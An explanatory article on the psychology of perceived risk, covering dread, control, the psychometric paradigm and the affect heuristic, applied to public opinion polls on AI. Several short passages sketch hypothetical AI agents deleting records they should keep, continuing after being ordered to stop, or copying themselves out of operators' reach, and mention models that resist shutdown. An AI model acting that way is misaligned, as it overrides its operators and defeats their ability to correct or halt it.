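# How dread and perceived loss of control shape public judgments of AI risk

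## Perceived risk and the three meanings of control

Perceived risk is how risky a person judges something to be. It can differ greatly from an analyst's estimate based on the probability and size of a harm, and researchers have tried to explain why since the late 1960s. They began with nuclear power and have since studied many other technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the worry about AI concerns control: whether individuals can limit its role in their lives, whether governments can restrain the companies that build it, and whether anyone can stop a system that behaves badly.

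*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey of US adults released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions.

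These answers are compatible. The survival question didn't specify how disaster would happen, so respondents could honestly answer "very concerned" whether they had in mind terrorists with an AI-designed virus or machines that nobody can switch off. The other question made anyone who feared both dangers pick one, so the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI at all may be well above 33%. It is unclear from the two answers who or what people expect to do the harm, and whose control they expect to fail.

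### Calculated risk and perceived risk

Risk analysts usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people. Its expected harm is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 deaths a year. A second plant has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Its expected harm is 0.000001 × 10,000, which is also 0.01 deaths a year. By this measure the plants are equally risky, but many people would rather live near the first one because the second could wipe out a town. Their judgment that the second plant is worse is an example of perceived risk.

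Calling a risk "perceived" does not imply that the perception is mistaken. An analyst who ranks risks by multiplying probability by deaths has chosen to leave out illness, who bears the danger, and whether those people agreed to it. Someone who disagrees with the ranking may have the probability wrong, or may care about something the calculation omits. For AI's risk to human survival, there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability, so the analyst's number is also a judgment, though perhaps a better informed one than the public's.

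The study of perceived risk grew out of a disagreement between the public and experts over nuclear power. The industry expanded quickly in the mid-1960s on a promise of clean, safe energy, but public opinion then turned against it. People feared sudden disasters and slow damage to the environment, while experts and government officials insisted that the technology was safe. Many officials first assumed that the public exaggerated the danger because it lacked the facts, and that more information would calm it. Later research gave this view little support. Information alone often failed to change people's minds, and many of their reactions followed from features of a hazard that technical assessments handled poorly, such as unfairness in who bears the risk or exposure without consent.

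In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer and a dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer public values without surveying the public. *Social benefit versus technological risk* compared accidental deaths from technologies already in public use with the benefits of those technologies. The argument relied on a large assumption, that society reaches an acceptable balance of benefit and cost by trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can use the historical record to estimate how much risk a society is willing to tolerate. Economists call this a revealed preference approach.

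Starr's best-known conclusion was that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they take them voluntarily, as in driving a car, than when someone else imposes them, as with an accident at a nuclear plant. By that ratio, people who accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from an activity they had chosen would accept a chance of only about 1 in 10 million from a comparable hazard imposed on them.

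Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with is weak, because they may not know about a risk or may be unable to do anything about it. Starr conceded part of this, noting that authorities or dogma could distort public acceptance of involuntary risks. When Paul Slovic and other psychologists later asked people directly, most said that the existing risk from most activities was too high. The gap between voluntary and involuntary risks was also much smaller than Starr had claimed. The psychologists also found that people tend to see voluntary risks as more controllable, so some of what Starr attributed to choice may be due to control.

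AI gives another reason to doubt that people who use a technology accept it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. By Starr's reasoning, that rise suggests growing tolerance, but fewer than one in ten would give an unsupervised AI the final say over who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients have a medical procedure first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI to play no part in it at all. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the research, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". People who use AI because it is expected of them are hardly choosing freely, and even those who choose to use a chatbot have not agreed to let an algorithm assess a parole application.

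### Personal, institutional and technical control

Personal control is a person's sense of being able to avoid, limit or choose their own exposure to a hazard. A loan applicant lacks it when every bank in town scores applications with AI and none offers another way to apply. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, has measured this sense fairly directly. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of US adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while only 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. In the same survey, 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier, and 21% were unsure what they wanted.

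Control also extends to work. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, treats control largely as a matter of careers, meaning what workers have a say in and who profits from what they make. When voters in the pollster's research had to choose whether economic disruption or AI "falling out of human control" worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption. The commentary argues that the two worries overlap for many workers, because a person whose employer gives their tasks to a machine has lost control of something important even if the machine is perfectly obedient.

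Institutional control is the belief that governments, companies or other bodies can restrain a technology and those who use it, for example that a regulator could force a company to withdraw an unsafe chatbot. Americans show little confidence in such control. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from June and July, found that 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Neither question measures the belief exactly, because a person can think that the government has done too little but is able to do more.

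Technical control is people's ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might set an AI agent to tidy its file storage, only for the agent to begin deleting records it should keep. If an engineer can halt the agent and restore the files, the company still has technical control. It has lost that control if the agent continues after being ordered to stop, or has already copied itself to a machine the engineer cannot reach. Personal and institutional control, as polls measure them, are beliefs, whereas technical control is a fact about systems and the people who run them, so the public can badly overestimate or underestimate it.

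Each of these kinds of control can exist without the others. A passenger in a driverless taxi has almost no personal control over how it drives, but the operator can stop the whole fleet and the city can revoke its licence. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer has plenty of personal control and can switch it off, but a government would struggle to recall the model because it would have to find all the copies. A dictator with a perfectly obedient surveillance system has technical control that no court or parliament restrains. The main dependence among the three is that institutional control depends on technical control, since a law that orders a company to shut down a system achieves nothing if the company cannot do it.

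Everyday language blurs these three meanings of control. Suppose a survey includes the question "Are you worried that AI is getting out of control?" A job applicant may say yes because software rejects applications before any human reads them. Another respondent may say yes because technology companies seem to do as they please and the legislature does not act. A third may say yes because they have read about models that resist shutdown. All three are counted in the same percentage, but a right to opt out would satisfy only the first, a stronger regulator only the second, and better engineering only the third.

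Real survey wording is often more specific than this but still allows more than one reading. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The article introduces the poll with the possibility that powerful models could evade human control and hurt humanity, which is the technical reading. The people it quotes raise other concerns. A teacher in Utah complains that the president lets AI companies do whatever they want. A truck driver in Minnesota pictures self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night and fears for his job. Neither was commenting on the human-control item itself, so the quotations don't show how respondents understood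 it, but they make it hard to assume that respondents had only the technical meaning in mind.

Researchers' own terms can be just as broad. *Born to Fear the Machine?*, on genetic and environmental influences on attitudes toward AI agents, draws on a scheme that divides anxiety about AI into four dimensions. One dimension, fear of losing control over AI, includes worries that AI will malfunction, cause unforeseen problems or escape human oversight, and that people will misuse it, so a high score could reflect any of these. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, uses "loss-of-control anxiety" for distress about systems that monitor people or make decisions they cannot explain, with privacy, bias and lack of transparency as the main themes. This is mostly about losing personal control, and a patient could feel it because of a hiring algorithm that works as its makers intended.

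### Misuse, loss of control and threat models

In discussions of AI safety, "loss of control" has the narrower meaning of losing technical control over AI systems, whether suddenly or gradually. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI as a tool. In a pure case of misuse, technical control is intact, and the harm occurs because the system does what a malicious user wants, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account.

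The Quinnipiac question about humans and autonomous agents roughly follows this line, but many harms fall on neither side of it. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans who considered AI unsafe explained why in their own words, and their main reasons were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Malicious use is misuse, but inaccurate information, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose, is an ordinary malfunction as long as the chatbot's maker can still correct it or switch it off. "Too little control" could be a complaint about engineers or about legislators, though its pairing with regulation suggests legislators. Misuse can also turn into loss of control, as when someone deliberately releases an agent with instructions to spread and then finds that nobody can stop it.

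A threat model makes such distinctions explicit by specifying who or what could cause a harm, through what steps and under what conditions. In a threat model for misuse, a criminal group might obtain a model that is good at finding software flaws, use it against a hospital that has not updated its systems, and demand a ransom. In one for loss of control, an agent with broad access to a company's servers might pursue its task in a way its operators did not intend, and copy itself elsewhere before they can revoke its access. Laying out the steps lets critics dispute each one and engineers look for ways to block it. Answers to opinion polls almost never include these steps, but AI researchers who warn of losing control often try to supply them. A person can have a well-founded fear without a threat model, but it is then hard to say which safeguard would address it.

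### Who counts as "the public" and as an "expert"

In survey research, "the public" normally means the adult population of one country, as represented by a sample. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, all from a standing panel. Pew recruits the panel by drawing residential addresses at random, which gives nearly every US adult some chance of selection. It then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, education and party. Such results describe Americans and may not hold for other countries, or for the narrower groups that some pollsters report on, such as voters or workers.

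Opinions also vary widely around the average. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may make people less worried, or less worried people may be more willing to use it, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

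"Expert" is an even looser word, so each use needs to specify the person's field, where they work, and who chose them. Someone who trains AI models may know a great deal about technical control and little about how regulators behave. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults with a separate survey of people with expertise in AI. The two groups' views on personal control were closer than one might expect. Of the experts, 46% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their own lives, compared with 59% of the public, and slightly more of the experts wanted more control (57% against 55%). Evidently, knowing how a system works does not give a person a way to opt out of it. Experts' views also varied by employer. More control was wanted by 61% of those at colleges and universities and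 50% of those at private companies, so a survey that drew its experts mainly from industry would have found a smaller share wanting more control.

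## How psychologists measure dread

Starr inferred which risks people accept from the risks they already lived with. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs asked people directly. Their article, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, founded the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers use statistics to find the few dimensions behind the ratings. Two dimensions have turned up repeatedly, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covers qualities such as being dreaded, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and uncontrollable, and unknown risk covers qualities such as being new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood.

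### The 1978 questionnaire

The 76 respondents were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. The researchers described the League as generally liberal and environmentally minded, so the sample did not represent Americans as a whole. The respondents judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, vaccinations, handguns, smoking and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the original instructions as closely as they could (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

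One group of respondents judged risk and another judged benefit. The risk group considered the chance of dying from each activity, for everyone it affects. For electricity, that meant coal miners as well as people who might be electrocuted. Respondents ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so an item with a score of 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the lowest. The benefit group did the same for benefits to society, including jobs, income and enjoyment, and was told to ignore the risks, so for swimming they were supposed to count swimsuit sales but not drownings.

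Both groups then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable, meaning that more safety would not be worth the cost. Participants who wanted a different level of risk said how many times safer the item would have to be or how much riskier it could be. The researchers divided perceived risk by this adjustment to get an acceptable level of risk. In the 2013 version, for example, the risk group gave motor vehicles an average score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

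In 1978, participants judged that an item should be safer in half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. Perceived risk did not systematically rise or fall with perceived benefit, but acceptable risk rose somewhat with it. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, on a scale from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent relationship) to 1 (the two rise in step). This result modestly supported Starr's view that people tolerate more risk from things that benefit them more. Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find the correlation in their data, and their participants judged that an item should be safer in only 26% of cases. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that many of the 30 items had become less dangerous in the intervening decades.

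In the last part of the questionnaire, everyone rated every item on nine seven-point scales. The table lists the scales, with average ratings for three of the items from the 2013 study.

| Characteristic | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Immediacy of death or injury | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
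| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Deaths at one time | one at a time | large numbers at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Dread | common | dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

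The wording of some scales affects what can be concluded from their ratings. The control scale measured personal control, meaning whether an exposed person could avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence. It did not cover whether a regulator could close a plant or an engineer could stop a reactor. The dread scale contrasted risks that people have learned to live with and risks that they have "great dread for", so a respondent who was calm about reactors could still give them a 7 because other people were frightened of them.

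### From ratings to dimensions

Thirty items rated on nine scales produce 270 averages, which are hard to take in at once. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that reduces them to a few dimensions. It is easier to follow with a smaller example, so the next table uses four hazards and three characteristics. The ratings are invented, and each represents an average over many respondents.

| Hazard | Dreaded (1–7) | Fatal (1–7) | Unknown to science (1–7) | Perceived risk | Dread score | Unknown score |
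|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Food additive | 2 | 2 | 6 | 15 | −1.1 | +1 |
| Large dam | 6 | 5 | 2 | 45 | +0.8 | −1 |
| Nuclear reactor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 | +1.1 | +1 |

The analysis starts from the correlations between the characteristics. Hazards that score high on dreaded also score high on fatal, so the two columns have a correlation of 0.95. Neither column correlates with the unknown column, because each level of dread includes one well-understood hazard and one poorly understood one.

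Factor analysis then looks for a small number of underlying scales, called factors, that could account for these correlations. Two are enough here, because dreaded and fatal are so strongly correlated that one factor can stand for both, and unknown needs its own. A characteristic's loading is its correlation with a factor. Dreaded and fatal each have a loading of 0.99 on the first factor and 0 on the second, while unknown has loadings of 0 and 1. The two factors capture 98% of the variation in the three ratings. A researcher names each factor after looking at which characteristics have high loadings on it, choosing a label such as "dread risk".

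Each hazard then receives a score on each factor. To calculate the reactor's dread score, a researcher converts its dreaded and fatal ratings into standard deviations from the column average (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a column's entries from their average) and takes the mean. The reactor is 1 standard deviation above average on dreaded and 1.26 above on fatal, so its dread score is about 1.1. The scores can be plotted on a map, with dread increasing from left to right and unknown from bottom to top. The reactor would be at the top right and bicycles at the bottom left.

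A regression, finally, finds the weights that best predict perceived risk from the two scores. For the invented data it gives approximately

perceived risk = 32.5 + 20 × dread score + 5 × unknown score.

For the reactor, the equation gives 32.5 + 22 + 5, or 59.5, very close to the 60 in the table. An increase in the dread score adds four times as much perceived risk as an equal increase in the unknown score. An equation with three adjustable numbers will come near almost any four points, so the close fit is unimpressive and real studies need many more hazards.

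In the original 1978 data, two factors captured 80% of the variation in the nine characteristics, but they didn't match the later labels neatly. Fischhoff and colleagues called them "technological risk" and "severity". The dread rating loaded on both technological risk (0.67) and severity (0.60). Controllability grouped with technological risk in 1978 but with dread in 2013, so it is unclear which factor it belongs to.

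The 80% figure measures how well two factors summarise the characteristics, not how well they predict perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that their two factors explained about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk. Each step up in dread raised the predicted risk by 4.4 points, while each step up in unknown lowered it by 4.5. Among these 30 items, being poorly understood did not make a hazard seem riskier, and people gave some of their highest risk scores to handguns, smoking, firefighting and police work, whose dangers are familiar.

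### Nuclear power and the map of hazards

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) soon extended the questionnaire to more hazards and added students, members of a business and professional club, and a group of experts. The four groups gave similar average ratings on the nine characteristics, and all of them rated nuclear power at or near the undesirable end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, and other power stations also produce electricity, but respondents considered both more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded. Something besides radiation or electricity itself must therefore have contributed to nuclear power's reputation.

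Respondents' high ratings of nuclear risk reflected how much harm they thought an accident could do, as well as how the prospect made them feel. The researchers asked them to estimate how many deaths each hazard causes in an average year and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous one. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. A government-sponsored study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in the next year. "Prompt" excludes deaths from later cancers, but even allowing for those, many respondents had a much larger disaster in mind than the engineers did.

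Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987), in the journal *Science*, brought the method to a wide scientific audience. Its best-known figure is a map of 81 hazards, based on ratings of 18 characteristics, including threats to future generations and whether those who bear a risk also get the benefits. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein use the same map in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are in the corner for hazards that are both dreaded and poorly understood. Nerve gas and large dams are dreaded but better understood. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are unfamiliar but arouse little dread, and bicycles and power mowers are low on both dimensions.

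The higher a hazard's score on dread risk, the riskier laypeople judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. Dread mattered more to these views than any other factor. Some studies have also found a third factor, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) describes as the number of people exposed.

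A hazard's position on the map can change. By 2013 nuclear power ranked only tenth of the original 30 on unknown risk, although respondents still considered it highly catastrophic. Commercial aviation had become less dreaded, and vaccinations had become both more dreaded and more unknown. The samples were too small for a firm comparison, but people's ranking of the 30 items by risk had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Researchers have since applied the method on a much larger scale. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduces the Basel Risk Norms, which rate 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine dimensions.

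### The affect heuristic

Risk and benefit probably tend to go together in the world, if only because people abandon dangerous activities that do them no good. But people often judge an activity to be less risky the more beneficial they think it is. Someone who thinks pesticides are very useful, for example, tends to think they are fairly safe. Ali Alhakami and Slovic studied this inverse relationship in 1994 and found that it depended on people's overall evaluation of an activity. People who felt favourably towards an activity judged its benefits to be high and its risks low, and those who felt unfavourably did the reverse.

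Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, with "affect" meaning a feeling that something is good or bad. The feeling can be much milder than dread. A person may have a faintly pleasant association with natural gas and a faintly unpleasant one with food preservatives, and answer questions about both from those associations without considering evidence.

The founding study does not necessarily contradict this. It found little relationship between the average risks and benefits of its 30 items, but people differ in how they combine the two. Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis by Tiemann and Tiemann that identified "polarized" respondents, who saw beneficial activities as low in risk, and "trade-off" respondents, who saw some activities as both beneficial and risky. Averaging the two types together can cancel out their opposite patterns.

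Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested the heuristic with two experiments in 2000. In one, people judged risks and benefits under time pressure. The inverse relationship between the two judgments became stronger, as expected if people rely more on feeling when they have less time to think. In the other, participants read a short passage about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. The passage described either the technology's benefits or its risks as high or low, and didn't mention the other.

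As predicted, people who read that a technology's benefits were high tended to judge its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about its risks, and people who read that its risks were high tended to judge its benefits to be lower. Learning that reactors supply a lot of cheap electricity doesn't directly tell people whether a reactor will melt down. Most likely, the passage improved their general feeling about reactors, and they drew on that feeling when they judged the risk. Some participants may instead have inferred that society would not rely on a technology this useful unless it were reasonably safe. That inference is weak, but the experiment doesn't fully exclude it.

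### What averaging hides

Most psychometric studies average each rating over all respondents before calculating correlations. This makes the relationship between dread and perceived risk look stronger than it is for individuals, and in some cases can reverse it. In an invented example, Ann rates reactors 7 for dread and 5 for risk, Ben rates them 5 for dread and 7 for risk, and both rate bicycles 1 on each scale. The averages are 6 and 6 for reactors and 1 and 1 for bicycles, so dread and risk appear to rise together. But Ann, who gave reactors a higher dread rating than Ben did, gave them a lower risk rating.

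Slovic and colleagues, the founders of the method, checked their own data for this problem by calculating the correlations in two ways from 95 laypeople's answers on the 30 original hazards.

| Correlation of perceived risk with | Across 30 hazards, using averages | Across individuals, mean of 30 hazards | Across individuals, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Severity of consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
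| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Desire for risk reduction | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other explains. Dread therefore explained about 46% of the differences in average perceived risk between hazards, but only about 4% of the differences between people for a typical hazard. The paper called this "modest support" for applying its theory to individuals.

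They also had reasons to expect low figures. Careless answers and unusual ways of using the scale distort one person's ratings much more than they distort an average. And if everyone in a sample dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some of them consider it riskier than others do, even if it is the reason they all consider it risky. Gardner and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid this second problem by recruiting people with very different opinions, including environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among their 367 respondents, they found many of the same relationships that had appeared in averaged data.

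Later studies have been more critical of averaging people's ratings. *Searching for New Directions for Energy Policy* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) reviews two of them. Marris and colleagues found that some of the strong correlations between characteristics in averaged data did not hold for individuals. Michael Siegrist and colleagues attributed more than 60% of the variation in a set of ratings to differences between people or to measurement error, and concluded that a model built on averages could not explain laypeople's perceptions.

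*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) points out, however, that researchers who stopped averaging usually changed their question as well. They had been asking why people see nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, and began asking why one person sees nuclear power as riskier than another person does. A drop in explanatory power could come from either change. The characteristics of hazards are an obvious place to look for why people rate reactors as riskier than bicycles, but a less promising place to look for why two people disagree about the same reactor, unless they also disagree about what the reactor is like.

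### How the choice of questions shapes the answer

A factor analysis can find dimensions only among the characteristics that researchers put in the questionnaire. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged this and cited a study of industrial facilities in which people described their concerns in their own words. None of them mentioned future generations, although questionnaire respondents had shown concern for them when asked to rate that concern. Other researchers asked people how similar pairs of hazards were. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, even though homicide had quite different ratings from the other two on the usual characteristics.

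The two dimensions emerged from lists of very different hazards, and they are less reliable when people rate one hazard at a time. *Credible Threat*, a study of attitudes to coronavirus and climate change, found no clear set of factors for either hazard using the traditional analysis. For climate change, questions about how well the risk was known grouped with questions about threat, dread and morality. *Public health crisis as a stress test* covers US perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality consistently formed one factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists consistently formed another, but other characteristics shifted between factors.

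The most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm has been Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics. One of his complaints is that the standard list of dimensions leaves out an important factor, whether people think a technology interferes with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports two studies that added questions about this, one on nuclear waste and one on a possible disaster like Chernobyl. The answers predicted perceived risk much better than the usual dimensions did. When all of them were included in the same regression, the usual dimensions lost most or all of their predictive power.

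If that result holds generally, dread ratings may have been a proxy for a moral objection that the questionnaires didn't measure. But "tampering with nature" may also be just another way for people to express disapproval of nuclear power, in which case it would predict their risk ratings very well without explaining them.

### Whether dread causes perceived risk

A correlation between dread and perceived risk doesn't show which comes first. People might judge reactors to be risky because they dread them, or dread them because they have decided, perhaps on good evidence, that they are risky. A general dislike of nuclear power could also produce both ratings. In addition, dread risk scores partly reflect whether a hazard is certain to be fatal and can kill thousands at once, and such a hazard is risky by almost any definition. A high score may therefore reflect a sober estimate of harm without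 any strong emotion.

Sjöberg argued that the general attitude comes first. In *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches*, he dismissed the explanatory power of the psychometric model as a "statistical illusion" created by averaging. He also said that cultural theory, a rival approach that traces people's fears to their social values, explained only about 5% of the variation in perceived risk. Using a representative sample of Swedes, his own model predicted the perceived risk of nuclear waste from attitude to the technology that produces it, general sensitivity to risk, and a specific risk judgment. Together these explained well over 60% of the variation between individuals.

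That is far more than dread explained in the founders' individual data, but the comparison makes Sjöberg's model look better than it is. One of his predictors is itself a judgment of risk, and another, attitude to nuclear power, is very close to the perceived risk he wanted to explain. He treated attitude as a cause of perceived risk, but a survey that measures both at the same time can't rule out that people dislike nuclear power because they think it is risky.

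Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, made broader criticisms. He argued that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty carries little weight, and that researchers have measured dread badly and exaggerated its power. He also argued that the many replications defenders often cite don't show that the method is valid, because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. That is a fair objection to relying on replication alone, but it is less damaging to the narrower finding that people rank hazards in a stable order, which Fox-Glassman and Weber reproduced more clearly than the paradigm's other results. Their results also count against his claim about novelty. When they predicted perceived risk from all nine characteristics together, each one-point shift towards "new" went with a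 rise of about 14 points in perceived risk, even though hazards with high scores on the broader unknown dimension did not seem riskier.

Defenders of the method have mostly responded to criticism by claiming less for it. Slovic and colleagues had already written in the 1980s that there was "no universal cognitive map" and that people look at hazards from several perspectives. In *Risk Perception*, Siegrist and Árvai (2020) sorted 40 years of research into three approaches, which focus on the characteristics of hazards, the characteristics of the people who judge them, and the heuristics those people use. Siegrist had earlier criticised averaged data, so his continued use of the first approach does not mean he accepts all of its methods. Under this classification, the psychometric dimensions help explain why some hazards worry the public more than others, but researchers also need to know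 about the people making the judgments to explain why those people disagree.

Research on the affect heuristic also shows that the two sides agree more than their language suggests. Finucane and colleagues changed people's view of a technology's benefits and found that their judgment of its risks changed too. This result, from Slovic's own collaborators, is better evidence than any survey for Sjöberg's claim that a general attitude can influence perceived risk. It doesn't show that dread in particular has the same effect, because the researchers changed how favourably people viewed the technology and did not try to frighten them.

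Slovic and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which people would judge hazards described only by a list of characteristics. The researcher could then make one hazard more catastrophic than another while keeping everything else the same. They warned that some combinations of characteristics might not exist in reality and that people could find such abstract descriptions hard to judge. Dread is also harder to vary this way than a death toll, because telling people that a hazard is dreadful will not necessarily make them dread it.

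## Why lack of control raises perceived risk, and what trust does

Questionnaires about dread usually include two questions on control: whether people can avoid harm from a hazard through their own efforts, and whether they face it by choice. Researchers often combine the answers with ratings of fear, fatality and catastrophe into a single dread score. If the answers are not correlated, that score is a poor measure of how much control people feel they have.

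### Whether control is part of dread

*Public health crisis as a stress test*, a University at Buffalo study, examined COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For two of these four risks, ratings of uncontrollability and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, distinct from dread and the unknown.

A plausible reason is that fatality and catastrophe describe the harm a hazard can do, while control and choice describe a person's relationship to it. A mountaineer chooses a deadly activity and relies on skill to survive it. A commuter has little choice about breathing exhaust fumes, which may kill slowly or not at all.

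Averaging several risk ratings into one dread score can hide large differences between people. Suppose a survey on AI averages five seven-point ratings: dreaded, fatal, catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. Carla thinks AI could cause a disaster but is confident that she can keep it out of her own life, so she answers 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2. David doesn't expect AI to kill anyone, but his employer makes him use it all day, so he answers 3, 3, 2, 7 and 7. Both have a dread score of 4.4.

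A high dread score for AI is therefore weak evidence that people feel they have lost control of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the control ratings separately, though those ratings would cover only personal control.

The Buffalo result comes from one country and four closely related health topics, and it held for only two of them. Control may still group with dread in judgments of AI, as it did in Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings of 30 older hazards, but researchers would have to check this before using one to measure the other.

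### Why people accept risks they can steer

Personal control can make a risk more acceptable in two ways. It can make accidents seem less likely, because people expect to avoid them by being careful. It can also make people willing to tolerate more risk, because someone who has chosen a danger usually gets the benefit and can stop. A skier may know exactly how often skiers break their legs and consider the risk worth taking, yet object to a much smaller risk from a factory next door.

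Driving illustrates how control affects perceived likelihood. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average. It argues that people are therefore unmoved when they hear that self-driving cars are safer than the average human driver, because most believe they drive better than average themselves.

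Suppose the average driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash each year, and one driver believes her own chance is half that, 1 in 20,000. A self-driving car that is 20% safer than the average driver would give her a 1 in 12,500 chance. By her own estimate, she would increase her risk by 60% if she let the car drive, and the car would have to be more than twice as safe as the average driver to reduce her risk.

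Some drivers who think they are safer than average are right. Most drivers could be safer than the mean if a reckless minority caused most of the crashes. But many people overrate themselves, a tendency psychologists call illusory superiority. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) consider this tendency alongside distrust of algorithms in *How safe is safe enough?*, which examines why people demand extreme safety from self-driving cars.

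Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists, who have no control of a car to give up, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. This is consistent with drivers' reluctance coming partly from losing control, although people on foot also have more to gain from fewer human mistakes.

### Experiments with adjustable algorithms

Surveys of drivers can't separate the wish for control from other differences between drivers and pedestrians. Experiments can isolate it better because researchers can give some people a little control and others none. The best-known experiments concern algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) documented it in five studies.

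Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to reduce algorithm aversion in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In a university laboratory, they asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks, from 0 to 100, of 20 American high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

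One group had to choose between the model's forecasts, unchanged, and their own, and only 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. The second and third groups also predicted more accurately than the first, because more of their members relied on the model.

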